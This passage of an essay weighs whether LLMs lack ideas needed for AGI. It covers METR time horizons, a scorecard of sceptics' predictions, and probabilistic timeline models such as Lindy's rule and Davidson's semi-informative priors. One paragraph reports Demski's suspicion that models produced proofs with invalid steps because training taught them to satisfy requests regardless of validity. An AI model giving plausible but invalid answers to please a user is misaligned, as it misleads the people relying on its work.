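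Demski thinks the difference is one of degree, and that LLMs have mostly crystallized intelligence with a little of the fluid kind. He cites an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained an LLM on a function's inputs and outputs without showing it the function. The model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a new label to ideas it already had. He argued that a child, by contrast, works out what a chair is largely alone and learns the word afterwards. But he grants that a trained LLM has a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fairly fluid intelligence, so he does not share Ruthenis's all-or-nothing view.

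Demski accepts that transformers have at least one hard limit. Even a transformer many times the size of the brain could not track nested parentheses beyond some depth, whereas a person can keep going with enough effort. But he thinks transformers may match the quick, intuitive part of human thought, and that developers can build slower reasoning on top of it.

### New concepts and the mathematics of 2026

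Benson-Tilsen's most important claim is that LLMs do not form concepts of their own. They learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. A mathematician publishes the proof but omits the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small habits of mind that ruled out bad directions. A model can therefore learn people's discoveries without learning how to make new ones.

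Demski replies that changes in training have raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only predicts text can at best do what people can write down in quantity. Training the model on people's judgements of its answers raises the limit to what people can *recognise* as good, even if they couldn't have produced it. Reinforcement learning with a verifier raises it again, to whatever a computer can test, and the useful reasoning steps need not appear in any human text.

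One upper limit proposed in the debate for such a system is the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. Demski doubted whether LLMs could reach it. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they typically gave a plausible proof with a basic error, usually a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer versions still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot. He suspected that the models understood valid proof steps well enough, but that training had taught them to satisfy the request even if that meant using invalid steps.

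The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 did much to settle that doubt. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof that assumed its own conclusion. But the human contribution was large. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

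The human share was much smaller a month earlier, when an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Better methods had reduced this to c^n, with *c* getting smaller but staying above 1, and the exponential time hypothesis was that *c* could not be brought arbitrarily close to 1. A running time of 2^o(n) contradicts that hypothesis, because the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were √n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000.

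People still chose the question, which computer scientists had stated precisely long before. But the model can't have copied the answer from its training data, because no such algorithm was known and many experts believed none existed.

Neither result proves that the model formed a new concept. Every theorem follows from axioms people already knew, so a very large and well-guided search through old ideas could in principle reach it. Mathematicians can investigate how much of these two proofs came from such a search by looking in them for definitions and methods that are useful elsewhere.

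In comments on his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen said he would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate, in a field that needed them. He would have been impressed if an LLM had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. A list of definitions would not impress him, because a short script could print thousands by combining known properties of mathematical spaces, and a few would probably be useful.

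Benson-Tilsen also proposed training a model on text that covers momentum and rotation but has everything about angular momentum removed. The experimenter would then give the model some examples and time to think, and test whether it can answer questions about angular momentum. A commenter, Nick Tarleton, expected that a reasoning model would pass, and would notice the relevant quantity by itself after a few suitable problems. Benson-Tilsen reconsidered the example and found it badly specified. Textbooks now use the cross product to express angular momentum, but physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined the cross product, so it was unclear whether the experimenter should remove that too. He added that he would not be very surprised if a model did what Tarleton described.

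Most concepts took shape gradually and left traces throughout related subjects, so it may be impossible to remove one cleanly from a training set. The capacity that matters most to Benson-Tilsen's case therefore has no agreed test, and a forecaster should be cautious about treating its absence from current systems as established.

### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is easier to measure. Benson-Tilsen holds that further training gives an LLM more concepts, but that this takes a lot of data and mostly yields what the data already contained. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

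Demski changed his mind about this limit when he read about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The entrants adjusted the architecture and made more passes over the same data. By Demski's account, they got transformers to about GPT-2's level.

Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, because GPT-2 was much weaker than the models of 2025. Demski replied that his own earlier theory had ruled out reaching even GPT-2's command of language with human-scale data. He had thought that transformers couldn't represent human concepts properly, and so had to memorise many separate cases where a person would learn one general rule. The entrants had small budgets, so he found it plausible that a larger effort would reach GPT-4's level or higher. Larger models also generally learn more from the same data. Demski compares current LLMs to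 a parrot that has studied the whole internet, and suggests that some of their failures to generalise may come from being too small.

BabyLM shows that part of the gap comes from choices developers could change. A company with trillions of tokens has little reason to use less data. But Demski's step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on human-scale data is an extrapolation, and the competition provides no direct evidence for it.

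Benson-Tilsen's own test is whether a model can perform as well as current LLMs with 300 times less data, which for K2-Horizon would mean about 57 billion tokens. He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times might have been a better figure, and that he was really thinking of ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads 50 books a year from the age of ten will have read 1,500 by 40. Ten times that, at 100,000 words each, is 1.5 billion words or about 2 billion tokens. That is some 8,500 times less than K2-Horizon used, so the figure of 300 is lenient. He would not count a small model that learned by imitating the internal activity of a large one, because the large one had already used the data.

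A system that needs a lot of data to learn can still do well in mathematics and programming, where it can generate its own problems and check its own answers. But it would struggle in a new company or a young science, where only a few examples exist. Benson-Tilsen also worries that methods that need a great deal of data tend to level off. He treats poor sample efficiency as a sign of missing ideas, in which case no amount of extra data would fix it.

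### Learning that lasts

The argument that LLMs have a gap in continual learning rests on the fact that their weights change during training but stay fixed in ordinary use. A model can use its context, the text currently in front of it, but each new conversation starts with the same weights as the last. Demski agrees, and says that in this sense a trained LLM has only crystallized intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the obvious remedy, continuing to train the model while people use it, would help much. He thinks that with a similar architecture and methods, the model would still learn slowly from a lot of data, and would still not pick up an analogy in minutes or rebuild an old concept to fit a new case, as people do. If he is right, continual learning and sample efficiency are largely the same problem.

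Demski expects developers to work around it. Contexts are getting longer, models are getting better at learning within them, and training improves the way they reason. He imagines an LLM that gets steadily better at proving theorems. Past some point, it could improve only by inventing abstractions suited to the particular problem while it reasons, without any change to its weights.

The results so far fit both accounts. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal within one session if the software saves the model's notes. But the test does not measure whether the model would still have the skill a month later without those notes. Retaining skills in that way is closer to what an employee does in the first six months of a job, and long-term memory was one of GPT-5's weakest areas.

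Notes may turn out to be good enough, since a lawyer with poor recall and excellent files can still practise law. But notes would be a poor substitute for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of two research projects will succeed.

### Staying on course through long work

In March 2025 Ruthenis argued that real agency means keeping to a goal even when a task becomes far more complicated than the patterns a model memorised in training. LLMs seemed to him as bad at this as they were at the time of GPT-3.5. Software agents failed once the code became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He thought larger models took longer to fail because they had memorised more patterns.

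The evaluation group METR measures something close to this. It has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long each one takes. Then it gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner, but it would fail about half of such tasks. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less.

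*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every five months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that its set of research and software engineering tasks contained few that the newest models failed.

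METR then added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Whatever the exact figure, Ruthenis's description of 2025 would not lead one to expect an increase from half a minute to a full day of skilled work.

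The best-supported objection is that these tasks are too tidy. Lee points out that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal may change halfway through. METR's own follow-up work supports this. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

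In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work, and finds much shorter horizons than the benchmark suggests. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, so the gap is widening. If messy work merely cut every horizon by the same factor, the real-world horizon would instead double as often as METR's and reach any given level a little later. The evidence of slower growth covers only four months at one company, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's investigation found that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress there.

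The smooth curve on METR's chart is good evidence that the field keeps making progress, but weaker evidence that the recipe of 2026 could continue the curve by itself. Benson-Tilsen compares extrapolating from such a curve to seeing carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented other engines. The models on METR's chart did not all come from one recipe either, since o1 introduced a new kind of training.

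### Acting in the physical world

Text contains little about how much force it takes to open a jar, and a robot can't gather experience faster than real time. These limits on how the systems learn are reasons to expect an LLM to be clumsy at physical tasks, and LeCun's example of a learner driver is the usual illustration. Written tests can't settle whether it is. Demski notes that models used to show poor physical intuition on the HellaSwag benchmark and that newer ones practically ace it, but a model can pass such a test by describing everyday events correctly, without ever controlling a hand.

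This gap matters less for AGI than the others. Intellectual work doesn't need a body; a paralysed physicist, for example, can still do physics. Someone who requires an AGI to fix pipes or drive anywhere is using a stricter definition, which gives them a better case for step 1.

### How the predictions have fared

Several of the people in this debate committed themselves to statements that others can now check.

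| Prediction | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will not autonomously invent whole new fields (Ruthenis) | December 2023 | Holds as worded |
| Scaling up chains of reasoning will probably not lead to maths "being solved" (Ruthenis) | March 2025 | Looks poor |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked (Ruthenis) | March 2025 | Wrong about 3-SAT |
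| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond easily checked domains (Ruthenis) | March 2025 | Open |
| LLMs probably won't produce many interesting mathematical concepts by themselves in the next few years (Benson-Tilsen) | July 2025 | Not refuted |
| LLMs probably won't do insightful science by themselves in that time (Benson-Tilsen) | July 2025 | In doubt since the 3-SAT algorithm |
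| LLMs of 2027 will do much of what makes a bright PhD student interesting (Demski) | July 2025 | Not yet due, well ahead in mathematics |

The first prediction, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, was that LLMs and similar systems would not do "anything really interesting", which Ruthenis explained as an absence of "stellar scientific discoveries" that create new fields or revolutionise technology. This narrower prediction has held so far, but the broad one has failed, because the mathematics of 2026 is plainly interesting even though it founded no new field.

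A defender could fairly add that Ruthenis was writing about the training setup of 2023, before o1. But if reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning took LLMs out of the class he described, then it was much like the tweak he had imagined, and the better recipe was less than a year away when he wrote.

Ruthenis predicted misleading reports and gave a good account of how they go wrong. Scientists choose a problem that they already know has an accessible answer, which he estimated was about 90% of the work, and then pick the right hypothesis from the several that the model offers. The results of late 2026 don't fit this description. The problems were famous because experts had failed to solve them, and in the Riemann case a proof checker rather than a sympathetic reader separated the right answer from the wrong ones.

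Ruthenis also said what would change his mind. If maths *was* solved, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. A result on one hypothesis does not solve all of mathematics, and he expected some benchmark progress all along, but few single results could come closer to meeting his condition.

Benson-Tilsen's record is better, partly because his claims are harder to check. In July 2023 the commenter Ben Pace inferred from Benson-Tilsen's essay that, within three years, no language model would produce a new and useful concept that caught on widely in any existing field. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed. That period ended about three months before the 3-SAT result.

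### What performance reveals about design

All of these verdicts concern what systems can do, but step 1 is about how they work. Benson-Tilsen gives an example of how much the two can differ. Suppose you had never heard of search engines and didn't know that people had written the text on the screen. You would see a computer that could not write a poem yesterday but today, after a few keystrokes, produces work as good as the American poet Billy Collins's. You might conclude that it had learned to write poetry.

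Benson-Tilsen thinks people make a similar mistake with LLMs. When a person talks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, you can infer that they would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could modify them. The inference works because people have hardly any other way to become fluent. LLMs have another way, since training optimises them for short, scorable tasks with plenty of examples. He concludes that an impressive performance should make us think better of the system, and also make us think that the task required less general intelligence than it had seemed to.

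Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let G be the hypothesis that current recipes contain the ideas that general intelligence needs, N the hypothesis that they don't, and E some impressive performance. Then

P(G|E) / P(N|E) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(E|G) / P(E|N)]

For the search engine, the last ratio is about 1 and the poem is no evidence for G, because a machine that only retrieves text would produce the poem just as surely as one that understood poetry. Benson-Tilsen's second change of mind amounts to raising P(E|N), which brings the ratio closer to 1.

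Demski worries that this move has no natural stopping point. If a sceptic raises P(E|N) after each success, no performance can count as evidence, and the missing capacity becomes whatever AI hasn't done yet. He likens this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding God in whatever science can't explain. A sceptic can avoid the problem by fixing P(E|N) before the result comes in, for example by making a dated prediction. Ruthenis said in advance that he did not expect maths to be solved if he was right about LLMs, so he can't now treat it as unsurprising. Someone who shared that view and gave G a 20% chance would start with odds of 1 to 4. If the mathematics of 2026 was five times as likely under G as under N, the odds become 5 to 4, and the chance of G rises to about 56%. The factor of five is only an illustration, and someone who thinks that a vast search with a proof checker could have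 found the same proofs without the missing ideas would use a smaller number and could reasonably remain a sceptic.

Open-ended work is therefore more informative, since a system can't get through it by trying things until a checker approves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

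This is the lopsided pattern that Benson-Tilsen derived from the way people select recipes, which should count in his favour. But a more mundane explanation is that developers have trained models most heavily on tasks that can be checked automatically, so models have become good at those tasks. If that is right and models lack only practice, they should improve quickly at open-ended work once someone finds a way to score it, whereas if an idea is missing, they should improve slowly however much they practise. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, which slightly favours the mundane explanation, but the gap between performance on those tasks and on easily checked ones could still be widening.

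People learn judgement from very little feedback. A doctoral student may finish only three or four projects before having to choose the next one well, and it can take years to find out whether the choice was good. A learner that needs thousands of scored attempts can't acquire the skill that way, so current systems' trouble with open-ended work may be mainly a problem of sample efficiency. The 2026 record gives sceptics more support on sample efficiency than on mathematics.

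## How missing insights turn into years of waiting

For someone who thinks AGI still needs new ideas, the time until it arrives is a sum:

time to AGI = W_1 + W_2 + … + W_k + S

Here *k* is the number of missing insights, each W is the waiting time for one of them, and S is the scale-up, the period between finding the last insight and having a large, capable system that uses it. The sum applies if researchers have to find the insights in sequence, as Newman suspects they do. If they can look for all of them at once, the slowest search sets the date:

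time to AGI = max(W_1, W_2, …, W_k) + S

All these quantities are uncertain, so the formulas yield a range of possible dates. Anyone who concludes that AGI is decades away because it needs a new idea is assuming that the waits are long.

### Distance divided by speed

The simplest way to check that bet ignores individual insights. A forecaster estimates how much of the distance to human-level ability a field has covered in some period, assumes the same pace will continue, and calculates how long the rest will take. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, did this in 2012 after a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his old area had come 5–10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers he met the same question.

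If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole journey takes 20/f years at constant speed, so

years left = 20/f − 20

| Researcher | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
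| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

From about fifteen responses, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median date of 2392 for human-level AI (HLAI), the date implied by a 5% answer given in 2012.

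AI Impacts had also asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, about how far their field had come since they joined it. The 107 usable answers imply a median date of 2056. But answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field imply 2162, while those from the 69 with less than ten years imply 2044. The same method applied to the same survey therefore gives dates more than a century apart, depending on the respondents' experience. Perhaps most of the progress was recent and the veterans were averaging it with slower decades, or perhaps newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

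Constant speed is a doubtful assumption. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was speeding up. The answers to Hanson were more mixed. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists four reports of acceleration, two of slowing and three of no change. Over such long periods, changes in speed can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in the last 20 years, but its speed doubles every ten years. The distance covered *t* years after the start of that period is then proportional to 2^(t/10) − 1, and the field reaches human level 39 years from now, rather than the 380 years it would take at constant speed. If its speed halves every ten years, it never gets past 6.7% of the way.

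In 2014, Peter Norvig told Hanson that he agreed with Cardie about the rate of progress in language. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach human-level performance around 2094. Nine years later, Norvig and Agüera y Arcas argued that AGI had already arrived. Their standard for AGI is low, but the episode shows how poorly a rate measured before an important advance describes the years after it.

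Hanson has a more careful argument that doesn't need the percentages. According to AI Impacts, he reasons that if progress is not very lumpy and nobody knows how close the field is, it is more likely to be near the middle than five years from the end. That is reasonable if progress is smooth, but progress that depends on a missing insight is extremely lumpy, since a field can make no progress for a decade and then find what it needs within a month.

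### A constant rate of discovery

The standard model for events that arrive unpredictably is the Poisson process, in which an event has the same chance of happening in every short interval, whatever happened before. Suppose the field finds one insight every nine years on average, roughly the time since the transformer. The rate λ is then 1/9 per year, and the probability of exactly *j* discoveries in *t* years is

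P(j) = e^(−λt) · (λt)^j / j!

If researchers must find *k* insights in sequence, they fail to finish within *t* years whenever they make fewer than *k* discoveries. The chance that they do finish is

P(all k found) = 1 − e^(−λt) · [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For ten years, λt is 10/9, or about 1.11, and e^(−1.11) is about 0.329. With one insight missing, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − 0.329, or about 67%. With two missing, the chance of finding both is 1 − 0.329 × 2.11, or about 31%. With five missing, the bracket adds up to about 3.02, so the chance of finding all five is 1 − 0.329 × 3.02, or about 0.6%.

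If five searches can run side by side, each with its own rate of one in nine, the first success comes five times as fast as a single search would deliver it, after 9/5 years on average. Four searches remain, and the next success takes 9/4 years, then 9/3, then 9/2, then 9. The total is

9 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 20.6 years

or about 21, less than half the 45 years that the same five insights take in sequence.

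| Insights missing | All found in 10 years, in sequence | All found in 10 years, side by side | Average wait in sequence | Average wait side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 9 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 18 years | 13.5 years |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14% | 45 years | 21 years |

The step from one missing insight to five therefore matters more than almost any disagreement about the rate.

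The favourable figures for parallel search hold only if each of the five searches is as productive as the single one was. If the field instead splits a fixed number of researchers five ways, each search runs at a fifth of the speed, so the field still makes one discovery every nine years and all five again take 45 years. AI is presumably somewhere between these cases, since the field has grown but the best researchers can't work on everything.

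Forecasters have also applied the parallel version to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. In one model, described in Epoch AI's review of timeline models, emulation arrives when the last of four requirements is met: enough computing power, a project with the money to pay for it, a good enough scan, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. Epoch AI criticises the model for treating the four as independent, when better scanning would speed up the neuroscience. Missing AI insights could well help one another in the same way, which would make the real wait shorter than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

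Two other assumptions make the table too optimistic. First, it counts every big advance in the field as one that AGI needs. If only half are relevant, the average wait for a relevant one is 18 years, and the chance of finding one within ten years drops from 67% to 43%. Second, it leaves out the time needed for scale-up. If that takes five years, AGI within ten years requires finding the insight within the first five, and the chance of that is also 43%.

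### Lindy's rule

The rate of one in nine is itself a guess based on very little. Lindy's rule, a rule of thumb about technologies, books and other things that don't wear out, avoids having to guess it. The longer such a thing has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Applied to a wait, the rule is

P(wait under t) = t / (a + t)

where *a* is the number of years since the last advance of the relevant size. Alexander's 25% chance within three to five years, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, comes from this rule. For an advance as big as the transformer, *a* was nine when he wrote in May 2026, so the chance of another within three years is 3/12, or 25%, and within nine years it is 9/18, or 50%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, *a* is 16, and the same percentages take a little over five years and 16 years.

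The rule does count against anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is a long way off, because it gives a 75% chance that one will arrive within 27 years. But the chance doesn't reach 90% until year 81, and the average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls so slowly. The rule therefore doesn't support 90% confidence that AGI is at least thirty years away, or 90% confidence that it will arrive within ten years, which it puts at 53%.

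Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show where this formula comes from. They begin with the same Poisson process but treat λ as unknown. Their starting belief is proportional to 1/λ, because that is the only choice that gives the same answers whether you measure time in years or in months. After S events in T years, averaging over the rates that are still plausible gives

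P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

With S = 1 and T = a, this becomes a/(a + t), which is another form of Lindy's rule. Both methods currently give about a one in nine chance of an insight per year. That chance stays the same in the constant-rate model, but under Lindy's rule it falls to one in 18 after nine more years without an insight, because a long wait is evidence that the true rate is low.

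Uncertainty about the rate also changes what follows from needing several insights. Under the same assumptions, the chance of finding *k* insights in sequence within *t* years is

[t / (a + t)]^k

Over ten years, this gives a 53% chance of one insight, 28% of two and 4% of five, compared with 67%, 31% and 0.6% at the constant rate. Five insights in a decade are still unlikely, but about seven times more likely than before, because the field might be in a fast period without anyone knowing it yet. Long waits also get longer, with the median for five insights rising from 42 years to about 60.

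### What the age of something can tell you

The phrase "nine years so far, so nine more" can fairly be read in two ways. Alexander treats the second nine as a median, which gives a 50% chance of a transformer-sized advance within nine years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long the signals of alien civilisations might last, instead makes the *average* remaining life proportional to age. If the average remaining wait equals the time already waited, *a*, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years becomes [a/(a + t)]², and the chance of such an advance within nine years rises to 75%.

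A deeper objection is that age alone may not support any prediction. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had reached the same formula by arguing that you have no reason to think you are seeing a thing at a special moment in its life, so there is a 50% chance that you are seeing it in the first half. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, replies that this argument can't predict how long a particular thing will last. Before you know its age, you may well be as likely to see it in the first half of its life as in the second. Once you learn that it is nine years old, you also have to consider whether nine is young or old for something of that kind.

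*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, an earlier paper by Caves, applies the rule to Gott himself, who was 46.3 years old on 27 May 1993. The rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139, because it ignores what we know about human lifespans. Research paradigms have no such known lifespan, so the rule is more defensible for them. But forecasters still know something about them, if only the lengths of earlier gaps.

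Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects the rule to underestimate the remaining wait when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and only a short part of it has passed. For example, nobody would guess that a building finished a month ago will stand for only one more month. Sevilla and Erdil give the same warning about their own formula. For AI, the warning applies mainly to people who already have another reason to think big insights are rare, and they would have to state that reason.

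### Which advances to count

Alexander's choice of *a* counts time only from the most recent big advance and ignores the earlier ones. His six landmarks on the way to LLMs are neural networks, the multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning, the transformer, chatbots trained on people's judgements of their answers (2022), and chains of reasoning (2024). Sevilla and Erdil's formula can also use the gaps between the earlier landmarks. If the period starts with an event, S counts only the later events, because the first provides no information about the rate. If we date the first neural networks to 1955, the estimated wait varies widely depending on which landmarks count as big enough.

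| Advances counted | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only (Lindy's rule, a = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| All four since 2010 | 1.6 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| All six since 1955 | 4 years | 11 years | 23 years |
| Neural networks and deep learning only | 24 years | 71 years | 213 years |

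If AGI requires a step as large as deep learning, the earlier gap of 55 years is highly relevant, and including it raises the median from 16 years to 71. If a step the size of training on human feedback is enough, the median is four years. Alexander's 25% within three years is towards the short end of this range, but not at the very end.

The table is a little unfair to Alexander. With only one event, the formula works only if you assume an extra, imaginary success, so the first row includes one. Sevilla and Erdil recommend assuming it in every case, although they left it out of their example with three Chilean earthquakes. Adding it to the last row would cut that median from 71 years to 29, which is still three times Alexander's.

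The list has other problems that no formula can fix. It contains only ideas that led to LLMs, and leaves out AlphaGo's self-play and diffusion models, either of which might matter more to AGI than chatbots do. People also recognise breakthroughs late. A researcher in 2018 would probably not have ranked the transformer with deep learning, and the next paradigm may already exist in a paper that few people have read. Alexander thinks something like this is likely. He expects laboratories to keep to LLMs as long as scaling them up improves results, and if that stops, to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have. If he is right, the idea already exists, and the remaining wait is for laboratories to notice it and scale it up.

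### When the easy ideas go first

All the methods so far assume that the next insight is about as hard to find as the last. A sceptic can object that researchers find the easiest insights first, so later ones should take longer. The gaps between the dates on Alexander's list, which are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, don't obviously show this. But the recent entries are also smaller. Training chatbots on human feedback changed much less than deep learning did. Recent steps also look bigger than old ones of the same size, and nobody lists most of those old ones any more.

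Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers faster than almost any earlier field. He therefore expects faster progress than Lindy's rule predicts and calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

The reply depends on the field continuing to grow. If each insight takes twice as much work as the one before and the field doubles in size every nine years, the gaps stay at about nine years. If the field stops growing, the next gap is about 18 years and the one after that about 36. Growth has been fast enough to make Alexander's view plausible for the next insight, and AI systems that do research could speed it up further. But this growth is weaker support for a forecast that needs four or five more insights. The distribution called an "upper bound" also leaves a quarter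 of its probability beyond 27 years, so it isn't a bound in the usual sense.

### The Median Group's count of insights

In 2018 a research group called the Median Group tried to replace the guesswork with data by compiling a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and building an interactive model around it. The group defined an insight as a fundamental advance that let machines do more with the same resources. According to Epoch AI, the list included only insights at least as important as the LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997 that can retain information for longer than earlier ones. The group fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945 and extended it into the future.

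The user then supplied the share of the necessary insights that people had already found. If that share is *f* and the straight line began Y years ago, the calculation is Hanson's again, with a longer baseline:

years left = Y/f − Y

In 2026, Y is 81. A user who thinks people have found 90% of the insights gets an estimate of nine more years, one who thinks half gets 81, and one who thinks a tenth gets 729. The history of AI sets the rate at which people find insights, but the estimate depends mostly on the user's guess about how many they have already found.

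Users who didn't want to commit to one number could use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the total exceeds *x* times the number found so far is (1/x)^α. The chance that the wait is longer than *t* years is then

[Y / (Y + t)]^α

With α = 1, this is Lindy's rule again, but with the clock starting in 1945 instead of 2017. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after 3000. An α of about one quarter roughly reproduces all of those figures. It also implies an even chance that people have found less than a sixteenth of the insights they need, and anyone who finds that too pessimistic has reason to disregard the median.

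Epoch AI also questions the assumption that insights arrive at a constant rate. That assumption puts AGI too early if the first insights were the easy ones, and too late if growing investment speeds up discovery. Epoch AI's staff gave the insights model 3% of the weight when they compared five timeline models.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report, which received 28%, doesn't try to count insights. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and asks what that person should have believed in 2021 if they had learned only the number of researchers and the amount of computing power each year, and that AGI still didn't exist. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, which is stricter than most definitions because it includes the cost.

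He starts from Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* attempts that have all failed, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2), as though one success and one failure had come before the real attempts. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, 64 had failed by the end of 2020. The chance of success was then 1/66 for the next year and about 20% over the 16 years to 2036.

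But the same rule would have told the researchers of 1956 that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies that 50% as the reason the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Davidson keeps the structure and makes four inputs adjustable:

- the first-trial probability, or the chance of success on the very first attempt;
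- the number of virtual successes, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate;
- the start date, usually 1956;
- the definition of an attempt, such as a calendar year.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of virtual successes with a forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/100 and sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110.

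The first-trial probability matters most. To estimate it, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, which took a median of 75 years. From these and other comparisons, such as how often a technology transforms work, he arrived at a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He calls all these arguments fairly weak.

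With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and *n* failed years, his model reduces to

P(AGI within t years) = t / (N − 1 + n + t)

This has the form of Lindy's rule with N − 1 added to the years of failure so far. For N = 300 and n = 64, the total is 363 years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The two methods differ mainly in how many years of imaginary failure they add. Alexander adds none and starts the clock in 2017, while Davidson adds 299 and starts it in 1956. They also forecast different events, a new paradigm for Alexander and AGI itself for Davidson.

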